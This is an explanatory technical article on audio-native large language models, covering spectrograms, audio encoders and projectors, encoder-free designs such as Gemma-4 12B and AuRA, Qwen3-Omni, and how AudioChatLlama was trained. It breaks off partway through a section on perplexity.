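# Audio-native large language models and how they process speech and other sound without a transcript

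## What an audio-native model is

An audio-native model is a large language model (LLM) that takes in sound directly. A neural network converts a recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), which the model receives without a written transcript. The model can then answer questions about speech or other sounds in the recording, such as a piano or an engine. It usually answers in text, though some models also produce speech. Papers use different names for these models. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the abbreviation LALM, while *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) uses "speech LLM".

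In the older arrangement, called a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the words and a text-only language model works from the transcript. Both cascades and audio-native models let a person talk to a machine and get a sensible reply. Explaining how much they differ beyond the way their parts are connected is harder, and requires some terms from signal processing and language modelling.

### From air pressure to a spectrogram

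Sound is a rapid change in air pressure. A microphone converts the change into a signal, which a computer measures at fixed intervals, storing each measurement, called a sample, as a whole number. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples a second. Capturing a wave requires at least two samples per cycle, so a recording at that rate can't hold frequencies above 8,000 cycles a second.

A list of samples shows where a recording is loud or quiet, but most of what distinguishes one sound from another is hard to see in it. Most systems therefore compute a spectrogram first. A program takes a slice of about 25 milliseconds, works out how much energy it has at each frequency, moves on by 10 milliseconds and repeats. The results, placed side by side, form a picture with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. A vowel appears as a few dark horizontal bars, and an "sh" appears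 as a patch of high-frequency noise. Speech systems usually sort the frequencies into 80 or 128 bands, narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, in rough imitation of the human ear. The picture contains the words as well as the voice's pitch, loudness and rhythm, and any background sounds.

### Tokens, embeddings and the Transformer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the model's vocabulary has an index number and a corresponding embedding, a vector of perhaps a thousand or several thousand numbers that represents the token inside the network.

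The embeddings then pass through many layers of a neural network. The standard design for large language models is the Transformer, in which every layer uses a mechanism called attention to update the vector at each position with information from the positions before it. The vector for "late" therefore ends up different in "the train is late" and "the late king", although it starts from the same embedding in both. Training sets the numbers that govern these updates, which are called parameters or weights. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

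Only the first step of this procedure, the embedding lookup, requires text. After that, the network processes a sequence of fixed-size vectors. Vectors computed from sound can go in the same sequence if training has put them into a form the layers can use.

### Encoder, projector, backbone

Luo and colleagues describe the usual audio-native model as three components in sequence. An audio encoder turns the recording, normally as a spectrogram, into a sequence of vectors. A projector converts those vectors to the size the language model expects. The backbone is a language model already trained on text.

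Builders rarely train the encoder from scratch. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen-Audio*, started theirs from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Whisper's encoder processes the sound and its decoder writes the words, and builders of an audio-native model can keep the encoder and discard the decoder. The projector is often very simple. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio among the models that use a linear projector, which multiplies each vector by one learned matrix. Other models use a small network instead.

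A part of the model is frozen when its weights stay fixed while training changes other parts. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) describes a typical schedule in which the encoder stays frozen throughout. Training first changes only the projector, and later also adjusts the backbone through low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices that sit beside the original weights. Freezing a part reduces the computation needed for training and preserves what that part can already do. But a frozen encoder cannot learn to preserve sounds that its earlier training did not teach it to preserve, and when the backbone is frozen, the parts before it must do all the adjusting.

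Some models depart from the conventional three-part design. *AuRA* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate encoder after training. Its model cuts the spectrogram into patches and turns each patch into one vector, and the backbone's adapted early layers do the rest of the processing. It still counts as audio-native because it takes in sound as vectors, without a transcript.

### A late train, by two routes

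Suppose a person on a railway platform says "Great, the train is late" in a bitter voice while a dog barks. The three-second recording holds 48,000 samples, and its spectrogram has about 300 columns.

In a cascade, the recogniser turns this into the text "Great, the train is late." *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025) sets up such a cascade, with Whisper writing the transcript and a Llama model from Meta answering from it. The sentence is about seven tokens long, and the language model receives the same embeddings as if somebody had typed it. The transcript keeps the words and their order but loses the sound of the dog, the drawn-out "great", the speaker's accent, the pace and the echo of the platform. If a user now asks whether there is an animal nearby, the language model's input contains nothing that would help it answer.

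A transcript drops the bitter tone, but people seldom welcome a late train, so a language model can work out from the words alone that "great" is probably sarcastic. A correct answer to "Is the speaker pleased?" would therefore be poor evidence that a system had used the tone of voice. If the same person had said "Great, the train is here" just as bitterly, the words would suggest the wrong answer. Billa calls a task text-sufficient when the transcript holds nearly everything needed for the answer, and counts emotion and sarcasm recognition among the tasks that are not. The late train example suggests that sentences within one task can also differ in whether the transcript is enough.

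In the audio-native model, the recording goes through the encoder and the projector instead. Qwen-Audio's encoder produces roughly one vector for every 40 milliseconds of sound, or 75 vectors for this recording. These vectors and the embeddings of the user's typed question form one sequence, which the backbone processes as a whole. The vectors may carry the bark and the bitterness as well as the words, but the design doesn't guarantee that the model will use these cues. The encoder may have blurred the bark into the background, or the backbone may not use a cue that the vectors contain.

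In a cascade, the text model gets exactly the kind of input it was trained on, an engineer can replace either half without changing the other, and anyone can read the transcript to see what went wrong. However, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TASTE2* that because only text passes between the two halves, emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot influence the language model. The language model also has no audio to check when the transcript contains an error, such as "rain" for "train".

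A cascade can give the language model more than a transcript. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* also includes a cascade that adds a caption describing the audio. For the platform recording, the caption might mention an irritated man and a barking dog, which would let the model answer the question about an animal. But the caption is written before the question is asked, so the model can tell a user whether the dog barked before or after the word "late" only if the caption happens to mention it.

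### Scoring a transcript and scoring an answer

The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and counts the fewest changes that would turn one into the other: substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the correct transcript,

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

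If a speaker says "Great, the train is late" and a recogniser outputs "Great, the rain is late", one of the five words has been substituted, so the word error rate (WER) is 20%. "Great, a train is late" also scores 20%, although it preserves the meaning. WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors, but the total is divided only by the number of words spoken. A recogniser that produced eleven wrong words for this sentence would have five substitutions and six insertions, a WER of 220%.

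WER measures only the recovery of words, so a flawless transcript of the platform recording scores 0% even though it leaves out the dog and the bitterness. Even a recogniser that added "[dog barking]" would usually get no credit for it, because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, scoring programs commonly delete notes in square brackets before counting errors.

Tests of audio-native models more often ask multiple-choice questions about a recording. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. It only makes sense next to the chance level, the average score from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. A guesser's score also varies with luck. On a test of 100 four-option questions, it will fall between about 17% and 33% in 95% of attempts, so a model that scores 30% may have got nothing from the audio. Uneven answers raise the score a model has to beat.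 If 60% of the clips in an emotion test are labelled "neutral", a system that always answers "neutral" scores 60%. Careful benchmarks therefore include simple systems for comparison. *ESCUCHA* (2026), a test of Spanish speech, compares audio-native models with a cascade, text-only language models, human listeners and random guessing.

The difference between two accuracies is measured in percentage points. A model whose accuracy rises from 40% to 50% gains ten percentage points. It also answers 25% more questions correctly, which is equally true but sounds more impressive.

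### What "without intermediate text" can mean

People often describe audio-native models as working without intermediate text. This can mean that no text passes between the modules, that the model writes no transcript before its answer, or, in the strongest version, that nothing like text forms inside the model between sound and answer. Some of these claims can be true of a model while others are false.

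The encoder passes vectors to the projector, which resizes them for the backbone, so no text passes between the modules. This design does not determine what information the vectors contain. An encoder taken from a speech recogniser was trained solely to get the words right, so its vectors may mostly represent the words.

Whether the model writes a transcript before answering depends on its training and on the request. Chu and colleagues trained Qwen-Audio on speech, natural sounds and music together, and transcription is among its tasks, so a user can have it write down what a speaker said and then ask about the tone. Luo and colleagues also describe models that write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer, and that reasoning can easily begin by quoting the speaker. Moshi, which answers in speech, predicts the text of its own speech just ahead of the audio, according to Chen and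 colleagues. Users can tell whether a model wrote a transcript for a given answer by reading its full output, at least where the maker lets them see all of it.

A model's output and architecture cannot show whether something like text forms inside it, but there are reasons to suspect that it does. The backbone learned what it knows from written text, and an easy way for training to connect sound to that knowledge is to push the audio vectors towards what the corresponding words would have produced. Some training methods come close to making this an explicit goal, such as the one used for AudioChatLlama, a model trained to accept speech in place of typed text. Billa asks whether these models are in effect "cascades with extra steps".

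Answering that takes experiments on the hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer of the backbone to the next. A researcher can translate them into the model's own vocabulary and look for "train" and "late". Finding those words would not show that the answer depends on them, since they could be a by-product, so a second experiment has to remove the text-like part of the hidden states and check whether the answers get worse. Even then, the result may be a matter of degree, because a vector that encodes both the word "great" and the sour tone in which it was spoken contains text along with information that a transcript would leave out.

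## How sound becomes input to a language model

Qwen-Audio turned the three-second platform recording into 75 vectors, a number that follows from a few design choices. The 2023 model makes a good worked example because Chu and colleagues published the size of almost every step. Alibaba has since reused the name for the Qwen-Audio-3.1 family, five speech models launched in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-3.1系列语音大模型，全线降价最高达95%* (2026). The figures below are for the 2023 model only.

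### Thirty seconds through Qwen-Audio

Whisper processes audio in thirty-second pieces, each containing 480,000 samples at 16,000 samples a second. Each frame of the spectrogram covers a window of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, and a new frame starts every 160 samples. With a little padding at the ends, this gives 3,000 overlapping frames. A 25-millisecond window can separate frequencies about 40 cycles a second apart. A longer window would separate them more finely but smear short events such as the burst of a "t", so the length is a compromise.

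Each frame has 80 frequency bands, whose widths follow the mel scale, a measure of how high a tone sounds to a listener. A common formula for converting a frequency $f$ to mels is

$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

On this scale, the range from 0 to 1,000 cycles a second covers 1,000 mels, while 7,000 to 8,000 covers about 140, so most of the bands go to the low frequencies, where vowels and the pitch of the voice lie. The spectrogram now has 3,000 × 80 = 240,000 numbers, half as many as the recording had samples. The conversion mainly discards the exact shape of the wave within each window, along with small differences between neighbouring high frequencies.

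The spectrogram then goes into the encoder, a 32-layer Transformer with 640 million parameters that Chu and colleagues initialised from Whisper-large-v2. It first passes through two convolution layers, which slide small learned filters along it and together produce one vector for every two columns, or 1,500 in total. The 32 attention layers then update these vectors without changing their number. Each vector can depend on sound both before and after it, so the vector for the "t" of "train" can depend on the "rain" that follows. A pooling layer then merges each pair of neighbouring vectors, leaving 750.

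| Stage | Time covered by one step | Steps in 30 seconds | Numbers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 0.0625 ms | 480,000 | 1 |
| Mel spectrogram | 10 ms | 3,000 | 80 |
| After the convolutions | 20 ms | 1,500 | 1,280 |
| After the 32 attention layers | 20 ms | 1,500 | 1,280 |
| After pooling | 40 ms | 750 | 1,280 |
| Input to the backbone | 40 ms | 750 | 4,096 |

The last row reflects the backbone, Qwen-7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each. Whisper's vectors are narrower, and the projector has to widen them.

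The 750 vectors contain about 3.1 million numbers, more than six times as many as the original samples. They have room for more than the words, including a dog in the background or a bitter tone of voice, and a recogniser's encoder may keep more of these cues than its training would suggest. Chu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Whisper's vectors still carried information about background noise and researchers could reconstruct the original speech from them.

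A transcript is far shorter. Thirty seconds of speech at 150 words a minute contains 75 words, or about 100 tokens, compared with 750 audio vectors. Audio input therefore takes up about seven and a half times as many positions in the backbone, and each position uses memory and adds to the computation needed for attention. The number of vectors depends only on the length of the recording, so thirty seconds of silence also becomes 750 vectors, while a good recogniser would produce no text.

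### What the training objective rewards

Chu and colleagues train the system to predict text. For a recording $a$ and its accompanying text $x$, training tries to raise

$$P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{Encoder}_\phi(a))$$

which is the probability of the next text token $x_t$, given the text so far and the encoder's output. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights and $\phi$ for the encoder's.

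Suppose the model is being trained to output the transcript "Great, the train is late" and has reached "Great, the". If it gives "train" a probability of 0.8, the penalty at that position is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22. If it gives "rain" a higher probability and "train" only 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. Training adds up the penalties over the text tokens and adjusts the weights to lower the total. The audio positions add no penalty because they have no correct next token.

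The model is trained to predict only text, with the sound as a condition, so training encourages the encoder to keep a cue if it helps predict some text in the training data. With transcripts as the only targets, an encoder could discard the sound of a barking dog without increasing the training loss. This is one reason to train on many kinds of text about sound, as Chu and colleagues did with more than thirty tasks. The encoder also learns very little from words that the language model can already guess fairly well from the preceding text, such as "late" after "the train is".

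### Two encoders, or a vocabulary of sounds

A single encoder with a projector is easy to build because the recogniser and the language model already exist. A drawback is that the encoder processes the audio without access to the user's question, so the backbone receives the same 750 vectors whether the user asks for a transcript or asks about the dog.

A speech recogniser's encoder may not keep enough of the non-speech sound, so a model can use a second encoder as well. SALMONN, from the same year as Qwen-Audio, passes each recording through both Whisper's encoder and BEATs, a general sound encoder. Using two encoders takes more computation, and their combined output would make a long input. SALMONN shortens it with what Chu and colleagues describe as Q-Former-style attention. Q-Former is a connector that came from work on images.

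Such a connector holds a fixed set of query vectors, which it learns in training. Each query $q_j$ scores every encoder vector $h_i$ in its stretch of the recording, and the connector turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average:

$$z_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, V h_i, \qquad \alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot K h_i)}{\sum_k \exp(q_j \cdot K h_k)}$$

Here $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The number of outputs equals the number of queries, whatever the number of inputs. One query for each third of a second would turn thirty seconds of audio into 90 vectors, about as many as the transcript has tokens. Each vector then has to summarise three or four speech sounds, the voice and the background. The queries are also the same for every question, so asking about a dog doesn't make them extract more information about its bark.

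SpeechGPT turns speech into discrete tokens, like those used for text. It uses HuBERT, a network trained on unlabelled speech, to represent short stretches of sound as vectors. A clustering algorithm sorts such vectors into a fixed number of groups, and each new stretch of speech then gets the number of its nearest group. SpeechGPT adds these numbers to the language model's vocabulary.

A language model can predict these tokens as well as read them, so the next-token training used for text also works for speech. The model can produce speech by writing tokens that another network turns back into sound. Chu and colleagues list three stages in SpeechGPT's training: paired speech and text, spoken instructions, and "chain-of-modality" examples, in which the model writes out the question and its answer as text before it speaks. A model can thus take in sound directly and still rely on a transcript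 that it writes itself.

With 1,000 groups, each token carries at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, so fifty tokens a second carry at most about 500 bits. A second of 16-bit audio sampled at 16 kHz takes up 256,000 bits. The groups mostly separate one speech sound from another, so a bitter "great" and a delighted "great" may well produce nearly the same tokens. Continuous vectors avoid the loss from grouping, and most audio-native models now use them for input, though discrete codes are still common for output.

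### Leaving the encoder out

Google's Gemma-4 12B, an open-weight model from 2026, has no audio encoder. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) contrasts it with the smaller Gemma 4 models, which pass mel spectrograms through a 305-million-parameter encoder with two convolution layers and twelve attention-based layers. The 12B model cuts the raw recording into non-overlapping pieces of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds. It multiplies each piece by a single matrix of about 2.5 million weights to get a vector of 3,840 numbers, the backbone's input size. Thirty seconds of audio becomes 750 vectors, as in Qwen-Audio, but the backbone has to do nearly all the acoustic processing.

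Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* says the model leaves out separate encoders because they add to delay and memory use. Leaving out the audio encoder saves a modest amount of memory, since the one in the smaller models would add only about 2.5% to a model of this size. Leaving out the 550-million-parameter image encoder saves more. Another possible benefit is that an audio vector can interact with the user's question from the first layer, so in principle the question could influence how the model processes the audio.

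A piece of raw waveform is a poor description of a sound, however. Flipping the sign of every sample turns each push of air into a pull, but a listener hears no difference. The matrix's output also changes sign, and so does any weighted sum of that output. No weighted sum can therefore give the pitch, which is the same in both versions. Extracting the pitch from these numbers takes a nonlinear calculation.

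*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. et al., 2026) measured how quickly the backbone does this. The researchers ran 4,620 English sentences read aloud through the model and trained a linear probe, a simple weighted-sum predictor, on the vectors at each layer. They scored the pitch probe with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The score was −0.02 at the input, as expected from the argument above, and 0.93 by layer 4. Speech sounds took more layers to identify. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe for 57 speech sounds scored 0.04 at the input and peaked at 0.65 at layer 11.

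The fixed 40-millisecond pieces create another difficulty, because a speech sound can start partway through a piece. In the same recordings, nearly a third of the pieces that contained speech had less than 80% of their length inside a single speech sound. Leaving those pieces out hardly changed the probe's score, but Rahul and colleagues note that this does not show how well the model handles them, since the full and reduced sets overlap heavily.

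Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, asked whether Gemma-4 12B had in effect grown an encoder inside its own layers. By layer 3, its vectors closely matched an ordinary mel spectrogram, with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Similarity to speech sounds peaked at layer 8 and to words at layer 9, and similarity to the meaning of the whole sentence began to rise at layer 10. (The peak for speech sounds differs from the one Rahul and colleagues found. The two groups used different measures, and Harwath and colleagues tested the version tuned to follow instructions.)

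The researchers then tested how the accompanying text and image affected the model's processing of sound. They gave the model 1,000 recordings, each with a neutral sentence and a plain image, then ran the same recordings again with a request to transcribe, a request to name the emotion, or a real photograph. Up to layer 12, a quarter of the way through the model, the audio vectors stayed almost the same, with similarity well above 0.9. The early processing was therefore nearly the same whether the model was asked to transcribe the recording or judge its emotion.

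A further experiment tested whether this independence matters for answers. It used OmniBench, a set of 1,142 multiple-choice questions that need both an image and a recording. Harwath and colleagues kept the question, image and recording from influencing one another for a number of layers, then joined them. Gemma-4 12B answered 40.4% of the questions correctly when the inputs were together from the start. Keeping them apart for up to about 12 layers left that score roughly unchanged, but keeping them apart for longer lowered it to 25%, the level of guessing.

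So the first 12 layers, a quarter of the backbone, seem to have learned to do the job of the missing encoder. They hold 2.73 billion parameters. Harwath and colleagues trained small separate networks to imitate these layers on audio. One with 200 million parameters, about 7% of the size, matched them on emotion recognition and speaker identification but did worse on transcription, with a word error rate of 12.0% instead of 9.6%. A dedicated encoder could probably do the same job with far fewer parameters.

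It is less clear whether leaving out the encoder also harms accuracy. For translation of speech into English, the Gemma Team reports BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Across six languages, the 12B model, which has no encoder, scores from 0.2 points below to 1.5 points above a sibling that has an encoder and a language model less than half the size. The team presents this as evidence that an encoder is unnecessary for competitive results. But the larger language model should translate better, so the near tie suggests that its size partly made up for weaker speech processing.

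Harwath and colleagues also cite a benchmark by James Ding on GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts, online videos and audiobooks. The 12B model, which has no encoder, had a WER of 23.9%, against 11.8% and 11.1% for two smaller models in the same family that have encoders. This is probably the strongest evidence so far that leaving out the encoder hurts accuracy, though the models differ in other ways. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) ranked Gemma-4 12B 13th of 19 open models on broader listening tests.

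Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, also has no audio encoder, but its input is a rounded version of the spectrogram, so its layers do not have to rebuild one from raw samples. Harwath and colleagues found the same turning point in the smaller version of Inkling. Its OmniBench score stayed near 43.8% when they kept the inputs apart up to layer 12, but fell to about 37% when they kept them apart beyond that layer.

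### Teaching a finished language model to listen

Google trained Gemma-4 12B from scratch. AuRA, a model from Cheng and colleagues that drops its encoder after training, starts from the finished language model Qwen2.5-7B and leaves that model's original weights unchanged. AuRA takes in a 128-band spectrogram as patches of 16 columns, so each vector covers 160 milliseconds and thirty seconds of audio become 188 vectors. The program that prepares the input replaces a marker in the prompt with these vectors.

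The ability to process sound lives in low-rank adapters (LoRA) in the first four layers. Where an original layer computes $Wx$, the adapted layer computes

$$Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The matrix $A$ reduces the vector $x$ to $r$ = 256 numbers, and $B$ expands the result. A square weight matrix in this model has 12.8 million numbers, while its $A$ and $B$ together have about 1.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

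During training, the same recording also goes through Whisper's encoder, which serves as a teacher. Cheng and colleagues average the teacher's vectors over time until they line up with the 160-millisecond patches, and then push each adapted layer towards the matching layer of the teacher. For layer $i$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = 1 - \cos(\hat{Z}_i, \tilde{Z}_i) + 0.1 \times \text{MSE}(\hat{Z}_i, \tilde{Z}_i)$$

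where $\tilde{Z}_i$ holds the teacher's vectors, $\hat{Z}_i$ holds the student's after a small network has converted them to the teacher's size, and MSE is the average squared difference. The cosine term compares the directions of the vectors and the other term compares their sizes too. The model also practises transcription in the ordinary way. Training used 10,000 short recordings and 10,000 written questions and took about an hour and a half on eight graphics processors. Afterwards the builders throw Whisper away.

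AuRA scored 48.75% on a test of spoken questions in eleven regional accents of English, while a cascade of Whisper and the same language model scored 42.55%. AuRA took 0.40 seconds to answer on average, compared with 0.94 for the cascade. The cascade scored only 22.65% on Kenyan English, and excluding that accent reduces the accuracy gap from 6.2 points to 4.2.

The more informative comparison gave the language model a perfect written transcript of each question. The model scored 48.49%, almost the same as AuRA. AuRA's result is impressive for so little training, but it is about the best one could expect on a test whose answers depend only on the words. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may still lose emotion, tone and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), since the adapters learn from a recogniser. They also tested different numbers of adapted layers. Four layers scored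 best, while one scored 47.20% and eight scored 47.08%. These differences are small for a test of 494 questions and a single training run, so they are weak evidence about the right number of layers.

### Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5-Omni

The largest open and commercial models have mostly kept the encoder and worked on improving it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model for text, images, audio and video whose audio side follows the plan of Qwen-Audio but replaces almost every part. Instead of Whisper's encoder, it uses AuT (Audio Transformer), which the Alibaba team trained from scratch on 20 million hours of labelled audio. AuT takes a spectrogram with 128 bands, and its convolutions shrink the time axis by a factor of eight, so each vector covers about 80 milliseconds. During training, each vector could attend only to a window of one to eight seconds, so the encoder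 can process speech as it arrives and the backbone can start processing it before the user has finished talking.

About 90% of the AuT encoder's training data is for speech recognition, most of it Chinese and English speech with machine-generated transcripts. The other 10% is for general audio understanding. The encoder therefore learned mostly by transcribing speech, even though the full model never receives a transcript.

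Qwen3-Omni's backbone, called the Thinker, is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary Transformer layer, every vector passes through the same feed-forward network after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each vector, sends the vector to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their weighted outputs. The Thinker has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one vector. This lets the model store more information without becoming proportionally slower, which matters when every second of sound adds 12.5 vectors.

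A model needs to know when sounds occurred to answer questions such as whether the dog barked before or after the word "late". Language models usually represent position by rotating the vectors used in attention through angles that grow with position, so that attention can take account of how far apart two items are. Qwen3-Omni assigns 24 of its 64 rotation angles to time, 20 to height and 20 to width. For audio, the time position advances by one every 80 milliseconds. Video frames get their time positions from their actual times on the same clock, so a speaker's face and voice have nearby time positions.

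The team gave up part of that scheme in the successor, Qwen3.5-Omni. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), putting absolute time into the positions left wide gaps between the pieces of long videos, which weakened the model's ability to track time over long stretches. It also required training data spread evenly over many frame rates. Qwen3.5-Omni keeps the rotations but adds written timestamps in seconds, one before each piece of video and others at random intervals within audio. The input therefore contains some text again, but none of the speaker's words.

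The new AuT encoder compresses sound by a factor of 16, to 6.25 vectors a second, or one for every 160 milliseconds. The team states that the model accepts 256,000 tokens, or more than ten hours of audio. At this rate, ten hours of sound take up 225,000 tokens, which leaves 31,000 for the timestamps, the question and the answer. A timestamp of five or six tokens every ten seconds would use about 20,000 of those, so ten hours fit with little to spare. The same context would hold under six hours at Qwen3-Omni's rate and under three at Qwen-Audio's. Even when a recording fits, the model may fail to find a single remark in it.

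Audio input has become much shorter relative to text. Thirty seconds of speech takes up 750 positions in Qwen-Audio but only about 188 in Qwen3.5-Omni, less than twice the length of the transcript. Each vector therefore has to represent more sound. English speakers produce roughly 10 to 15 speech sounds a second, so one vector now covers about two of them. A short bark can share a vector with the start of a word, and the model can recover their order only if the encoder has recorded it in that vector.

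AuT's training also relies more heavily on machine transcripts, using 40 million hours of audio transcribed by the team's own speech recogniser, Qwen3-ASR. Any cough or sigh that the recogniser left out was missing from the training target. The Thinker was later trained on more than 100 million hours of audio and video, which may make up for some of these omissions, but it can only use what the encoder passes on.

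The Thinker in Qwen3.5-Omni mixes standard attention layers with a module called Gated Delta Net, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of the input. Standard attention stores vectors for every earlier position and reads all of them at each step, so the summary greatly reduces memory traffic when the context holds 225,000 audio vectors.

### Spoken output

Qwen3-Omni speaks through a smaller model called the Talker, which turns the Thinker's text into speech as the Thinker produces it. For every 80 milliseconds of speech, the Talker and a small helper network predict several discrete codes. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, each later code corrects some of the remaining error, and a light convolutional network converts them into a waveform. The Talker also receives the audio features directly, so in speech translation, for example, it can preserve something of the original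 speaker's voice and rhythm. The Qwen Team puts the theoretical delay before the first sound at 234 milliseconds. In these systems the user and the model still mostly take turns, but newer ones try to listen while they talk, which engineers call full duplex. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a version with two models of the same encoder-plus-language-model design, one deciding when to speak, stop or resume and the other working out what to say. A related model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, was released as a preview on 30 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026), it puts the user's audio and its own speaking state on a single timeline and hands slow tasks to a background model while the conversation continues. In the published tests, it kept speaking in 97% of the cases where the user only murmured agreement. A cascade that waits for a finished transcript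 would struggle to do this, because whether "yes" is encouragement or an interruption depends largely on timing and tone.

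## How AudioChatLlama was trained to take speech in place of text

A model that answers spoken questions would ideally learn from recordings of questions paired with good written answers, but few such recordings exist. Recordings with transcripts are plentiful because speech recognition researchers have collected them for decades, but a transcript only repeats the question. *AudioChatLlama* (Fathullah, Wu and colleagues, 2023) got around this with a principle called modal invariance, which holds that a language model should give the same response to a spoken prompt and a written one if they have the same meaning. Llama-2-chat, Meta's chat model of that year, could already respond to the written version, so its response could serve as the correct answer for the recording.

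### Why the target is a reply instead of a transcript

Training the connection between a speech encoder and a language model only to produce correct transcripts seems simpler, but it can leave the model unable to do other tasks. *BLSP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested this method a little earlier, with a small trainable adapter between Whisper's frozen encoder and a frozen Llama-2 model. The resulting model transcribed well but scored zero when asked to translate the speech or name the speaker's intent. For any one recording, the vector that the language model computed just before answering was nearly the same whatever the instruction (the cosine similarity was 0.99 or higher). The adapter had learned to produce vectors that made the model transcribe, regardless of the accompanying text.

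BLSP therefore uses a different training target. The researchers gave the language model each transcript with an instruction to continue it in fewer than 40 words, then trained the adapter so that the model would produce the same continuation from the recording. After training on 8.8 million such pairs, the system could follow written instructions about speech that were not in its training data. ChatGPT judged its answers acceptable for 88.5% of 1,460 questions about recordings. A cascade whose recogniser had the same encoder and training data reached 88.6%, and one that used the full Whisper model reached 91.3%.

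BLSP lost some of the exact wording of speech, probably because a continuation depends more on the gist of a sentence than on every word in it. Its word error rate on a set of TED talks was 23.1%. Adding one transcript to the training data for every nine continuations cut that to 8.1%.

### Audiobooks as prompts

Fathullah and colleagues dropped the instruction to continue and used Llama's reply. Their recordings came from the English part of Multilingual LibriSpeech, 45,000 hours of volunteers reading books aloud, split into pieces of up to 20 seconds. They gave each transcript to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat as if a user had typed it, with no system prompt. Llama wrote a response of up to four times the prompt's length, choosing the most probable token at each step.

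The audio encoder is a conformer, a Transformer whose layers also contain a convolution, so each layer combines information from distant and neighbouring sounds. It takes an 80-band spectrogram and produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds of audio. The researchers first trained it as a speech recogniser using connectionist temporal classification (CTC). In this method the network outputs either a piece of a word or a "blank" at every time step. Training raises the total probability of all the output sequences that reduce to the right transcript, so nobody has to mark where each word begins. The researchers then replaced the recogniser's output layer with a projection to 4,096 numbers, the size of Llama's embeddings.

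In the main training stage, the projected vectors take the place of a typed message in Llama's chat format. For a recording with transcript $x$, let $r = g(x)$ be Llama's response to the transcript. Training uses the same penalty as Qwen-Audio, with $r$ as the text to predict, but Llama stays frozen. The error signal passes back through Llama and adjusts only the encoder and its projection, so they learn to produce vectors that make Llama respond with $r$.

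Most sentences from audiobooks make odd prompts. One of the published examples begins "thus graciously the war i wage as witnesseth my hand tom gage", and Llama responds by refusing to forge a signature. Another breaks off in the middle of a French title, and Llama responds that the user seems to be quoting a book and asking what a phrase means. These exchanges are still usable as training data because the aim is only for Llama to respond to the recording as it did to the text. If Llama also refuses to forge a signature when given the recording, the encoder has conveyed something about a signed declaration.

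The encoder probably learns more from some responses than from others, though. When the transcript said that Raniero had married Francesca, daughter of Jacopo degli Uberti, Llama repeated all three names, so the encoder had to convey them to predict that response well. A remark that the user seems to be quoting a book would fit thousands of audiobook sentences, so the encoder could learn little from it about the words in any of them.

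### Forty audio vectors and ten text embeddings

Since Llama stays fixed during training, Fathullah and colleagues expected the encoder to learn vectors that resemble the embeddings of the spoken words. They checked this on a recording of about 3.2 seconds by computing the cosine similarity between each audio vector and each text embedding. The recording becomes 40 audio vectors, one per 80 milliseconds, and its transcript becomes 10 text embeddings. As the recording went on, the best match moved almost steadily through the sentence. The vectors from the deliberate silences at the start and end matched no particular embedding, and the word "Obama" matched only weakly. This is a single illustrative example, so it can't show how regular the pattern is.

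According to *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026), speech input can differ from text in two ways. The speech vectors may lie in the wrong region of the language model's embedding space, or their sequence may differ from a sequence of tokens. In the 3.2-second example the region is roughly right, but there are four times as many vectors as tokens. Llama evidently works despite this. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Audio for General-Purpose Speech Summarization*, Kang and Roy (2024) tried to remove the mismatch in sequence from a similar system by averaging the audio vectors over each word. On most measures, the system's summaries were slightly worse than with averaging at a fixed rate.

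### Perplexity, and what it rewards

The first test of AudioChatLlama measured how well each system predicted the response that Llama had given to the correct transcript. The measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(r_t \mid r_{<t}, \text{prompt})\right)$$

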